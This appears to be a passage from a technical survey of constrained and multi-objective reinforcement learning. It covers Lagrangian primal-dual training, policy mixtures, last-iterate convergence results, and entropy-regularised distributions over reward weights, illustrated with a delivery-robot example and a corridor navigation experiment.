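An owner who can't weigh a tenth of the range in speed against a tenth of the range in care may still be able to set a floor. In the earlier example, the robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its average care at 0.8 or more. Under the combined reward "speed plus $\lambda$ times care", Fast scores 1 and Careful scores $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the combined reward selects Fast, which falls below the floor. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it selects Careful, which has no speed. At exactly 1, Fast, Careful and every mixture of them tie, so the weights don't determine which mixture to use.

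The best policy is the earlier mixture of 20 per cent Fast and 80 per cent Careful, which has a speed of 0.2. Speed and care add up to 1 for Fast and Careful each, and to 0.8 for Middling, so any mixture with an average care of at least 0.8 has an average speed of at most 0.2.

The designer can still find this number using the multiplier. The highest value of the Lagrangian at a given $\lambda$ is $\max(1, \lambda) - 0.8\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.2. Finding the right multiplier therefore tells the designer how fast a safe robot can be, but not how to make the robot reach that speed safely.

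Fixed weights also do badly in larger tasks. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated agent that has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time and staying off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Of the 49 combinations, two produced a policy that met both requirements and did the main task well. When they added a third requirement, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that met all three and did the main task well. These results show how hard it is to find good weights by search. They don't prove that the task needs a mixture, because the grid was coarse and training is imperfect.

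### A few policies are enough

A mixture's return is a weighted average of its members' returns, so mixtures can reach every point in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' return vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For the robot, the hull is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

With $m$ constraints, an optimal mixture needs at most $m+1$ deterministic policies. Suppose an optimal mixture uses $m+2$ or more. Shifting probability between them while keeping the total at 1 and all $m$ constrained returns unchanged means satisfying $m+1$ linear equations in at least $m+2$ unknowns, so a non-zero shift exists. Either this shift or its reverse doesn't lower the main reward. We can continue in that direction until one policy's probability reaches zero, then drop that policy and repeat until at most $m+1$ remain.

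For example, a robot that chooses Fast 14 per cent of the time, Middling 10 per cent and Careful 76 per cent has an average care of exactly 0.8 and an average speed of 0.18. Replacing the 10 percentage points of Middling with 6 of Fast and 4 of Careful keeps care at 0.8, raises speed to 0.2, and leaves only two policies in the mix.

Meeting a constraint therefore takes a few weight settings in the right proportions, not a broad spread. As before, a robot that observes its speed weight $w$ produces the best mixture if one draw in five favours speed. Two settings are enough for this, though uniform draws from 0 to 0.625 work equally well. The distribution with the highest differential entropy that still meets the floor (−0.19) spreads 20 per cent of the draws evenly above 0.5 and 80 per cent evenly below it, but it is no better than the two settings.

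### How ordinary training produces the mixture

The usual training method, called primal-dual because it adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, produces the right proportions by accident. Suppose the robot picks the best choice for the current $\lambda$, and the algorithm then updates $\lambda$ with a step size of 0.1:

| Round | λ before | Best choice | Care | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
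| 1 | 0.99 | Fast | 0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.07 | Careful | 1 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | Careful | 1 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | Careful | 1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.01 | Careful | 1 | 0.99 |

The cycle then repeats. Each round of Fast raises $\lambda$ by 0.08 and each round of Careful lowers it by 0.02, so the robot chooses Fast in exactly one round out of five. Its choices over the cycle average to the optimal (0.2, 0.8), but the policy it uses in any single round is not optimal. A designer who stops training gets either Fast or Careful, depending on when they stop. Averaging the multipliers doesn't help either, because the best response to their mean, 1.03, is Careful.

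The average comes out right because $\lambda$ keeps a running account of missing care. Adding up the updates over $K$ rounds, starting from $\lambda = 0$, gives

$$\text{average care} \ \ge\ 0.8 - \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta K}$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero.

This average hides the fact that one episode in five has no care at all. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over $K$ episodes:

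$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(0.8 - \text{care}_k\big) \qquad\quad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ 0.8 - \text{care}_k\big)$$

In the weak sum, four careful episodes cancel one careless episode, so the robot's total is zero after every cycle. The strong sum grows by 0.8 per cycle and reaches 160 after 1,000 episodes. Earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods covered only the weak sum.

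Müller and colleagues also showed the difference in a small simulated task with five states, five actions and a reward that conflicts with the constraint. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint throughout training, although its average violation shrank. Changing the learning rate changed the speed of the swings but did not make them smaller.

### Keeping the past policies

Since the average over training is good, one remedy is to store every policy and draw one at random for each episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) does this with the APPROPO algorithm. The designer specifies a convex target set for the returns, such as "care at least 0.8 and speed at least 0.2". In each round, the algorithm picks weights that point from the target set towards the returns so far, and trains a policy to reduce the resulting weighted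 sum. If the training and the estimates of the returns are accurate, the distance between the mixture's returns and the target set falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the distance takes four times as many policies.

APPROPO only looks for a policy that meets the targets, so to maximise speed the designer searches over the speed target. A target of 0.2 is achievable and 0.3 is not. The method also accepts constraints other than simple floors or ceilings. Miryoosefi and colleagues use one to keep the distribution of visited states close to uniform. This constraint directly requires varied behaviour, which weight entropy can't guarantee. But it applies to the mixture as a whole, so one policy could cover only the left half of a map and another only the right half.

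Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, build a similar mixture from recorded data, without letting the agent act during training. They alternate between training a policy for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. To decide when to stop, they compare two values of the Lagrangian, one for the average of all the policies so far with the worst multipliers for it, and the other for the average multipliers with the best policy for them. Training stops when the gap is small enough that changing only the policy or only the multipliers would gain little. The algorithm has to estimate each policy's costs from data that other policies produced, so its assurance that the mixture meets the limits depends on how accurate those estimates are.

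Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that mixtures need a lot of memory and that individual members may badly violate the constraints. The $m+1$ result partly addresses the memory objection. If the estimated returns are accurate, the designer can solve a small linear programme after training to find the best mixture of the stored policies, then delete all but $m+1$ of them.

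The violations are harder to deal with. Suppose an episode is a day of 100 deliveries rather than a single delivery. A robot that randomly picks Fast or Careful each morning takes no care on any delivery about one day in five. A robot that picks again for each delivery makes about 80 careful deliveries every day, with a standard deviation of 4. Both meet the constraint on average, but the second is much more predictable from day to day.

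For a single delivery, though, any policy with a speed of 0.2 and care of 0.8 has to choose Fast one time in five. An owner who can't accept that needs a different constraint. *Direct Behavior Specification* suggests limits on how often a stated behaviour occurs, which are easier to interpret than limits on abstract costs. If at most 5 per cent of deliveries may be careless, the robot's best speed is 0.05. In longer tasks, the weights could also depend on the state, so that the robot is fast only where the streets are empty.

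### Keeping the multiplier running

Another remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) motivate it in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a monitoring task in which no fixed weights produce even a feasible policy, unless several policies tie for the highest weighted reward. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$.

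Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now give it a reward of 1 in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time in $R_0$, the most it can, which leaves too little for the other two places together.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that place forever.
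- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the weights provide no guidance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as input, using a range of multiplier values. This makes it a preference-conditioned policy. When deployed, the agent follows the policy for a short period, measures its returns, updates the multipliers and repeats. Changing the multipliers switches the agent between behaviours, as in the robot's five-round cycle, without the policy having to relearn each one. By contrast, when they ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the monitoring task, the policy took about 8,000 episodes to switch after the multiplier crossed 1.

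Their theorem assumes that the policy is perfectly trained, that some policy meets every constraint with a margin, that no single reward differs from its required average by more than $B$, and that the returns measured in each period are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run returns. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet every constraint with probability 1, and the average main reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum. For the robot, $B$ is 0.8, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the theorem guarantees a speed of at least 0.168, and the robot achieves 0.2.

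The guarantee doesn't cover the early episodes. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, the robot's first 13 deliveries are all Fast. The total shortfall in care is then about 10 and stays near that level, so its effect on the average shrinks over time. With $\eta = 0.5$, the initial run of Fast deliveries shortens to three, but the guaranteed speed falls to 0.04. Starting $\lambda$ near 1 avoids most of this problem, if the designer knows roughly where the tie is.

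The running multiplier spaces the careless deliveries more evenly than random draws from a fixed $p(\mathbf{w})$. It also corrects for mistakes. If Careful turns out to earn only 0.9 for care, a robot that draws Fast 20 per cent of the time averages 0.72, below the floor. With the running multiplier, each Careful delivery lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.01, so the robot makes eight of them for every Fast one and still averages 0.8. However, the robot has to measure its care while in use, which may be difficult when the constraint limits something like a small risk of an accident.

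Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the four requirements. The requirements took up only half of the agent's time and the agent had no main reward to maximise, so the experiment tested whether the method could meet constraints, but not whether it could find the best policy that meets them.

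### Making the last policy good enough to keep

The remaining remedy changes the training problem so that it has a single solution, which the policy can settle on. It adds action entropy with strength $\beta$ for the policy, and often a quadratic penalty for the multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) \;+\; \beta\,H(\pi) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lambda^2$$

The policy maximises this sum and the multiplier minimises it. The letter $\kappa$ now stands for the strength of the penalty on the multiplier.

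First set $\kappa$ to zero and leave out Middling. The robot's best response is to choose Fast with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\beta}}$$

This falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ it equals 0.2 at $\lambda = 1.14$, so a single multiplier now identifies the right mixture. Close to that point, each update with a step size of 0.1 removes 16 per cent of the remaining error. If $\beta$ is below 0.008, it changes so sharply with $\lambda$ that updates with the same step size overshoot by more each time, and the flipping returns. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that the safe step size for the multipliers is proportional to $\beta$.

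The drawback is some unwanted randomness. When Middling is available again and $\beta = 0.1$, the robot chooses it for 4 per cent of deliveries, and the robot's speed falls from 0.2 to 0.191 with no change in care.

Last-iterate convergence is a guarantee for the final policy rather than for a mixture. The table compares how much work is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the main reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and every violation below $\varepsilon$. All the results assume that some policy meets every constraint with a margin.

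| Method | Constraints | Work for error ε | Extra work to halve ε | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Every policy visits every state; nearly solves for the policy before each multiplier update |
| RPG-PD (2023) | One | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Keeps every action's probability above a minimum |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
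| Lu and colleagues, full policy solution | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Nearly solves for the policy before each multiplier update |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | None |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update and a good initial policy | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | Nearly solves for the first policy |

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* introduced RPG-PD, which updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time, using both penalties. Müller and colleagues extended the approach to several constraints, which required a new argument. They let each multiplier range up to a large maximum, so that any sizeable violation would greatly worsen the objective. But a quadratic penalty distorts large multipliers more, so they had to make the penalty very weak, which slows learning.

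Ying and colleagues achieved a faster rate but assumed that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. This holds if an episode can start in any state, but a robot that always starts from the same depot may never reach some streets. Lu and colleagues removed this assumption and kept the rate. They also analysed the cases between one policy update per multiplier update and a full solution. With a good initial policy and $K$ policy updates each time, the work grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^K}$. The exponent is 3.5 for one update, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three, so the first few extra updates bring most of the benefit.

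These are upper bounds, so a method with a worse rate in the table is not necessarily slower in practice. Müller and colleagues found that their method did better with hand-tuned settings than with those from the theory. Their formal result for learning in an unknown task bounds the strong sum of violations by a multiple of $K^{0.93}$, so halving the bound on the average violation takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. In their simulation, the swings died down much sooner.

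The 2023 paper also compared methods on a small task, using a step size of 0.1 for all. The ordinary method ended with a policy that broke the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first, then settled on a policy that met the constraint, with a slightly lower reward than the best possible. A second method, OPG-PD, reached the best reward with almost no oscillation and without an entropy term. It uses the previous gradient to take a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. Its guarantee covers one constraint and assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that an episode can start in any state.

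Most of these results are for tasks small enough to store a separate probability for every action in every state. Some extend to policies built from a fixed list of features, but none of the rates applies to a general neural network. The features also have to be very good. Halving $\varepsilon$ reduces the permitted approximation error by a factor of 256 for RPG-PD and 16 for Lu and colleagues' method.

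### Which penalties spread the weights

Action entropy spreads the robot's choices, but the quadratic penalty doesn't spread anything. It pulls every multiplier towards zero, where all the weight is on the main reward. At the solution, the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is zero:

$$V_{\text{care}} - 0.8 + \kappa\lambda = 0$$

Care therefore ends up $\kappa\lambda$ below the floor. With $\kappa$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, and without Middling, the multiplier settles at 1.08 and care at 0.69. The penalty speeds up convergence, reducing the work from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Lu and colleagues' analysis with full policy solutions.

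The designer can offset the violation by training with a tighter limit. Here, a floor of 0.914 brings care back to exactly 0.8. The right offset depends on the final multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand, but the designer can use Ying and colleagues' upper bound on the multiplier instead. With Careful as the safe policy and action entropy counted as part of the reward, the bound is 1.25. Raising the floor by $0.1 \times 1.25$, to 0.925, gives care of 0.81 and slightly reduces speed.

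Entropy on the multipliers works differently, and it requires multipliers with a fixed total. Le and colleagues set a maximum total $B$ and add a spare multiplier that takes up whatever the constraints don't use and has no effect on the policy. For the robot, $\lambda$ and the spare add up to $B$. If the designer rewards the entropy of their shares with strength $\alpha$, and there is no action entropy, the robot still mixes Fast and Careful only at $\lambda = 1$. Setting the derivative to zero again gives

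$$V_{\text{care}} = 0.8 + \frac{\alpha}{B}\ln\frac{B-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

| Penalty on the multiplier, strength 0.1 | Pulls λ towards | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.70 |
| Entropy, B = 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| Entropy, B = 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, B = 4 | 2 | 0.83 |

Entropy pulls towards equal shares, so its effect depends on whether the constraint needs more or less than an equal share. It makes the policy fall below the floor when $B$ is 1.25 and give up some speed unnecessarily when $B$ is 4. With several constraints, it also keeps a positive weight on those the policy already meets comfortably, so the policy gives up reward for margin it doesn't need.

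Le and colleagues' own method avoids a lasting pull of this kind. It multiplies each share by an exponential of the latest violation, then rescales the shares to sum to $B$. After $t$ rounds, this is equivalent to choosing the shares that maximize the share-weighted average violation so far plus an entropy bonus of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The bonus steadies the early updates and then fades. With $\eta = 0.1$, its strength is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 1,000.

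*Direct Behavior Specification* also normalises the multipliers, but includes the weight on the main reward in the total:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

This formula is a softmax. Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, the constant $a_0$ stands for the main reward, and $\lambda_0$ is the main reward's weight. The softmax is meant to prevent a constraint that takes long to satisfy from building up a huge multiplier and destabilising the policy. The formula has no entropy bonus, which would pull the main reward and every constraint towards the same weight, whatever the limits require.

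Including the main reward has two side effects. First, while the agent is still looking for a policy that meets the constraints, the constraints take up nearly all the weight, so the agent learns little about its main task. To fix this, the paper adds success on the main task as a further constraint. Second, if training minimises the weighted sum over all the normalised weights, including $\lambda_0$, it solves a max-min problem, maximising the smallest of the main reward and the constraint margins. The robot would then choose Fast for only 10 per cent of deliveries, which makes its speed and its margin on care both 0.1. Updating each $z_k$ only from its own constraint's violation avoids this, because the updates balance only when average care is exactly 0.8.

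## Learning which weights are safe in which state

A robot that drives through both empty and crowded streets could choose its reward weights based on where it is. The simplest way is to use a fixed rule. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) trains a balancing robot whose weight on balance rises as it tilts away from upright, with the remaining weight on navigation. The designer writes this rule, and it gives one weight setting for each tilt, so there is no spread of weights.

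Al Ozaibi and colleagues instead learn the rule as a distribution over weights. Their meta-policy takes the state $s$ and outputs $p(\mathbf{w} \mid s)$. An entropy bonus keeps this distribution wide, and penalties for breaking constraints narrow it.

### Two levels of policy

The lower policy is an ordinary preference-conditioned policy that receives no information about which objectives make up the task and which are subject to limits. The meta-policy's only action is to draw the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The lower policy uses them for $K = 5$ steps, and then the meta-policy draws again.

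Each level has a vector critic, with one output per objective. The upper critic $\boldsymbol{\psi}(s, \mathbf{w})$ predicts the returns if the lower policy follows $\mathbf{w}$ for the next five steps and the meta-policy then carries on as usual. Its training target is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r}^{(K)} + \gamma^K\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}' \sim p(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\boldsymbol{\psi}(s', \mathbf{w}')\big]$$

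where $\mathbf{r}^{(K)}$ is the sum of the reward vectors over the five steps and $s'$ is the state at the end of them. Because the critic keeps the objectives separate, a change in the multipliers immediately changes the score of every weight setting, without any new predictions.

The lower policy reuses old experience under new weights, much as Kubo and colleagues' method does, but it takes the extra weights from settings already in the replay memory instead of drawing new ones uniformly. Once the meta-policy starts choosing weights, the lower policy therefore trains on the settings that the meta-policy chooses most often.

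Training has three stages:

1. The lower policy trains alone, with each weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Both levels train together, without constraints.
3. The lower policy stops changing, the constraints take effect, and only the meta-policy and the multipliers continue to learn.

The stages address an instability that arises while the lower policy is still learning. The same weights lead to different behaviour from one week of training to the next, so the upper critic's predictions go out of date. Freezing the lower policy solves this, but it limits the meta-policy to behaviours the lower policy already has. If none of those behaviours avoids collisions, the meta-policy cannot avoid them by changing the distribution over weights.

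The multipliers follow a rule from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It reacts slowly and overshoots, since the total stays high after the violations have stopped. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for its change:

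$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ k_P\, e + k_I \sum e + k_D\, \max(0, \Delta c)\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the latest cost minus the limit, $\sum e$ is its running total, which cannot go below zero, and $\Delta c$ is the latest change in cost. Suppose the limit is 2 collisions and four episodes have 2, 6, 4 and 1 collisions. With $k_I = 0.1$ and no other terms, the multiplier is 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so it still rises in the third episode, when collisions are falling. Adding the other two terms, with $k_P$ and $k_D$ at 0.25, makes it 0, 2.4, 1.1 and 0.25.

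Stooke and colleagues reported that this rule gave better results than earlier methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the rule and an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

### Why the distribution widens and narrows

Two sets of weights are involved here. The designer fixes the task weights, which define success, while the meta-policy draws $\mathbf{w}$ to steer the lower policy. Let $R(s,\mathbf{w})$ be the task return that the upper critic predicts, and $C_i(s,\mathbf{w})$ the predicted cost for constraint $i$. The score of a weight setting is

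$$J_\lambda(s,\mathbf{w}) = R(s,\mathbf{w}) - \sum_i \lambda_i\big(C_i(s,\mathbf{w}) - b_i\big)$$

In each state, the meta-policy maximises the average score plus $\alpha$ times the entropy:

$$\int p(\mathbf{w})\, J_\lambda(s,\mathbf{w})\, d\mathbf{w} \;-\; \alpha \int p(\mathbf{w}) \ln p(\mathbf{w})\, d\mathbf{w}$$

As in the derivation of the soft minimum, the derivative with respect to $p(\mathbf{w})$ must be the same for every setting at the maximum:

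$$J_\lambda(s,\mathbf{w}) - \alpha\big(\ln p(\mathbf{w}) + 1\big) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for the density gives

$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid s) = \frac{e^{J_\lambda(s,\mathbf{w})/\alpha}}{\int e^{J_\lambda(s,\mathbf{v})/\alpha}\, d\mathbf{v}}$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution. The limits $b_i$ cancel, so they affect the distribution only through the multipliers. A setting that scores $\Delta$ higher than another is $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ times as likely.

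Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$. In open space, a careless setting might add 0.01 expected collisions, which lowers its score by 0.1 and makes the careful setting 1.05 times as likely. Next to an obstacle, the careless setting might add 0.5 expected collisions, which makes the careful setting 12 times as likely. The multiplier is the same in both places, but the distribution narrows near the obstacle because the critic predicts a larger difference in collisions there.

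The formula assumes that the critic is accurate and that the meta-policy can represent any density. A network that outputs only one bell-shaped peak would not cover two separate groups of safe settings.

The formula also gives a wide distribution whenever the score is flat, which can happen for bad reasons. If the lower policy has collapsed and behaves the same under all reward weights, every setting has the same score. The meta-policy then reaches maximum entropy even though the mutual information between weights and behaviour is zero.

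Frequent redrawing also flattens the score. Suppose the agent is 100 steps from a goal worth 100, with a discount of 0.99 per step. A setting that wastes the next five steps lowers the goal's value by only 1.8. At $\alpha = 2$, that setting is still 41 per cent as likely to be drawn as the best one, whereas at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is about 8,000 times less likely. If each draw lasted 50 steps, wasting them all would lower the goal's value by 14 and make the setting about a thousand times less likely than the best one, even at $\alpha = 2$. A short $K$ therefore raises weight entropy without making behaviour more varied.

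### The delivery robot with an entropy bonus on its weights

Suppose the delivery robot must maximize speed while keeping average care at 0.8 or higher. Before each delivery, a meta-policy draws the speed weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the lower policy chooses Fast if $w$ is above 0.5 and Careful otherwise. All weights above 0.5 have the same score, as do all those below, so the density of $w$ is flat on each side of 0.5.

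Without the constraint, Fast scores 1 and Careful scores 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each setting in the upper half is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as each in the lower half, so Fast has a probability of 0.88. With the constraint, the probability of Fast is $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\alpha})$, the same formula as with action entropy. This probability equals the required 0.20 when $\lambda = 1 + 0.5 \ln 4$, or 1.69, and the multiplier can settle there.

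| | Multiplier | Probability of Fast | Average care | Weight entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.33 |
| Care of at least 0.8 | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| Care of at least 0.95 | 2.47 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.49 |

The uniform distribution has an entropy of zero. The floor of 0.8 widens the spread of the weights, bringing them closer to uniform, because the robot's task had pulled them strongly towards speed and the constraint moves them past the middle to a less extreme position on the other side. A floor above 0.88 would make the distribution narrower than it was without a constraint. The direction in which entropy changes is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a constraint is working.

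The meta-policy's entropy also depends on the units of the rewards. If the designer records care in units four times as large, Careful earns 0.25 and the floor becomes 0.2. The lower policy now prefers Fast for every $w$ above 0.2, which is 80 per cent of the range. The meta-policy can still choose Fast for 20 per cent of deliveries, but the other 80 per cent of its draws must fall in the remaining fifth of the range. Its entropy is then −0.83 instead of −0.19, although the behaviour is the same.

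### What the entropy costs

An entropy bonus makes the meta-policy choose some weights that are worse for the task. A comparison with a simpler distribution limits how much worse the result can be.

Measure the size of the weight space so that the whole space has volume 1. Let $R^*$ be the benchmark return, and consider all settings that meet the constraints and have a return within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. Let $v$ be their share of the space. A distribution $q$ that is uniform over these settings meets the constraints, earns at least $R^* - \varepsilon$, and has an entropy of $-\ln(1/v)$. The meta-policy's distribution $p$ has the highest total of return and entropy bonus among all distributions that meet the constraints, so

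$$\mathbb{E}_p[R] + \alpha\, h(p) \ \ge\ R^* - \varepsilon - \alpha \ln\frac{1}{v}$$

No distribution on a space of volume 1 has an entropy above zero. Dropping $\alpha\, h(p)$ therefore leaves the inequality true:

$$R^* - \mathbb{E}_p[R] \ \le\ \varepsilon + \alpha \ln\frac{1}{v}$$

If good, safe settings fill half the space, the loss from entropy is at most $\varepsilon + 0.69\alpha$. If they fill a thousandth of it, the limit is $\varepsilon + 6.9\alpha$. A larger tolerance $\varepsilon$ usually increases the share of settings that count as good, which shrinks the $\alpha$ term, so the designer can choose the $\varepsilon$ that gives the lowest total.

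For the robot without a constraint, half the settings are optimal, so the bound at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.35, while the actual loss is 0.12. With the floor on care, the bound is less useful because the only settings that are safe on their own are the careful ones, which have no speed. A mixture can serve as the comparison instead. If some safe distribution falls short of the best return by $\varepsilon$ and has an entropy of $-D$, then by the same argument, the loss is at most $\varepsilon + \alpha D$. The mixture that puts 20 per cent of its draws in the upper half has $\varepsilon = 0$ and $D = 0.19$, which gives a bound of 0.10, while the actual loss is zero.

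These bounds cover a single decision. The meta-policy redraws its weights every $K$ steps and can lose something each time, so the total loss can be up to $1/(1-\gamma^K)$ times as large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 5$, this factor is about 20. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and, at every decision, a tenth of the settings are tied for the best score $J_\lambda$. With the multipliers held fixed, the bound is 4.6 per decision and 94 in total, which is close to the value of one goal in Al Ozaibi and colleagues' experiment.

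### The corridor experiment

Al Ozaibi and colleagues test the method in PointObstacle, a simulation in which a small disc moves through a corridor. The disc has to reach a series of goals that alternate between the two ends, for 1,000 steps. Slowly drifting obstacles crowd the middle, so the disc must cross a dangerous area on every trip. It observes its own position and velocity, the direction of the goal, and distance readings along 32 rays.

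The four objectives are reaching goals, making progress towards them, saving energy and avoiding collisions. Only goals count towards the task, at 100 each. The limit is two collisions per episode.

In the first two stages, the disc learned to reach goals but often far exceeded the limit. When the constraint took effect in the third stage, collisions fell and stabilised below two per episode. The task return also fell, though the disc kept reaching goals. These results are averages over three runs.

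Al Ozaibi and colleagues compared entropy bonuses of strength 2 and 0.2. Entropy was similarly high for both at the start of the second stage. Once the constraint was active, entropy fell less at 2 than at 0.2, and the disc still met the limit at 2. This is good evidence that the bonus keeps the weight distribution from shrinking in this task. They compared the two strengths only on entropy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra spread reduced the number of goals.

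They also show examples of the distribution at different points in the corridor. Before an obstacle, the meta-policy put more weight on avoiding collisions and varied that weight less. After the obstacle, the weight fell and the distribution widened again. The Boltzmann formula predicts this pattern, but a few chosen examples do not show how regularly it occurs. Plotting entropy against distance from the nearest obstacle over many episodes would be a stronger test.

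The task favours the method because progress and energy have no task weight, so the meta-policy can vary them with little loss of task return. Al Ozaibi and colleagues chose this to create a case in which many behaviours are equally good. A faster disc reaches more goals in 1,000 steps, so they are not quite right to describe every behaviour that reaches the goal as optimal for the task. Still, the task return conflicts with a spread of weights much less than it would if energy or comfort also counted.

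Because the four weights have no fixed total, part of the measured entropy may reflect only differences in scale between settings that favour the same behaviour. This part can be large. For any collection of ratios between the weights, a uniform distribution over all settings with those ratios has 3.2 nats more entropy than a uniform distribution over only those whose largest weight is above 0.99. (A nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm.) At $\alpha = 2$, the meta-policy gains 6.5 points of objective from this difference, more than it would lose by wasting several steps. Dividing each setting by its sum before measuring entropy would remove the problem.

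The experiment covers one environment and doesn't compare the method with any others. A constrained policy with an ordinary action-entropy bonus might have reached as many goals, with as few collisions and equally varied routes.

### Stable trade-offs or continual correction

Al Ozaibi and colleagues also observed, with concern, that the meta-policy can behave partly as a corrective controller, repeatedly changing the weights to keep the disc out of trouble. If it does this all the time, the four weights no longer describe a trade-off that someone could choose and keep, and only serve to let the meta-policy steer the other half of the agent.

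Frequent redrawing makes this hard to avoid. A 1,000-step episode contains 200 draws. If the meta-policy drew each weight uniformly and independently, the episode averages would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.02. Average weights would be nearly the same in every episode, so an owner who watched a hundred episodes would not see some that save energy and others that save time. Drawing once per episode from the same distribution would produce those differences without changing the entropy.

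It is also unclear how much a policy gains from changing its weights with the state, because a policy with fixed weights can already respond to the state. With a high fixed penalty for collisions, the delivery robot can still drive fast on an empty street and slow down on a crowded one. Lowering the penalty on the empty street widens the distribution over weights, but may not change how the robot drives. When the goal is to maximise a single task return under limits on average costs, some policy without a meta-policy is provably optimal, at least in finite tasks. Any advantage of switching weights must therefore come from the variety of safe behaviours or from easier learning.

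To settle this, Al Ozaibi and colleagues propose measuring how long a weight setting can stay fixed within an episode, how often the meta-policy has to intervene, and how much performance the setting retains compared with fully safe fixed policies. They plan to compare the front of safe fixed trade-offs with the front that limited switching can achieve, but have not yet published that comparison.

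### Requiring each weighting to be safe

The more established approach keeps the weights fixed for a whole episode and requires every available setting to meet the constraints. The goal is to find the constrained Pareto front, which is the set of policies that meet every limit and that no other safe policy dominates.

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats both rewards and costs as objectives and learns which weights lead to a policy that meets the limits. The method is called LP3, for learning preferences and policies in parallel, and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier is a special case of it. Another version, for designers who know only roughly what limit they want, learns a distribution over weights and a policy conditioned on them.

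The project's web page, *Set of Policies*, shows behaviours from this distribution for a simulated humanoid that has to run with limited effort. At the 5 per cent point of the distribution, one trained policy ran fast and flailed its arms. At the 75 per cent point, it kept the same running style but was slower and more controlled. In a walking task, raising the weight on moving left smoothly changed the humanoid's gait from walking forwards to walking diagonally and then to stepping sideways. These are only demonstrations, but they show differences in behaviour directly, which a curve of weight entropy doesn't do.

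Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid multipliers altogether. Their method, CoMOGA, draws one weight setting per episode and looks for the smallest change to the policy that improves every objective in proportion to its weight:

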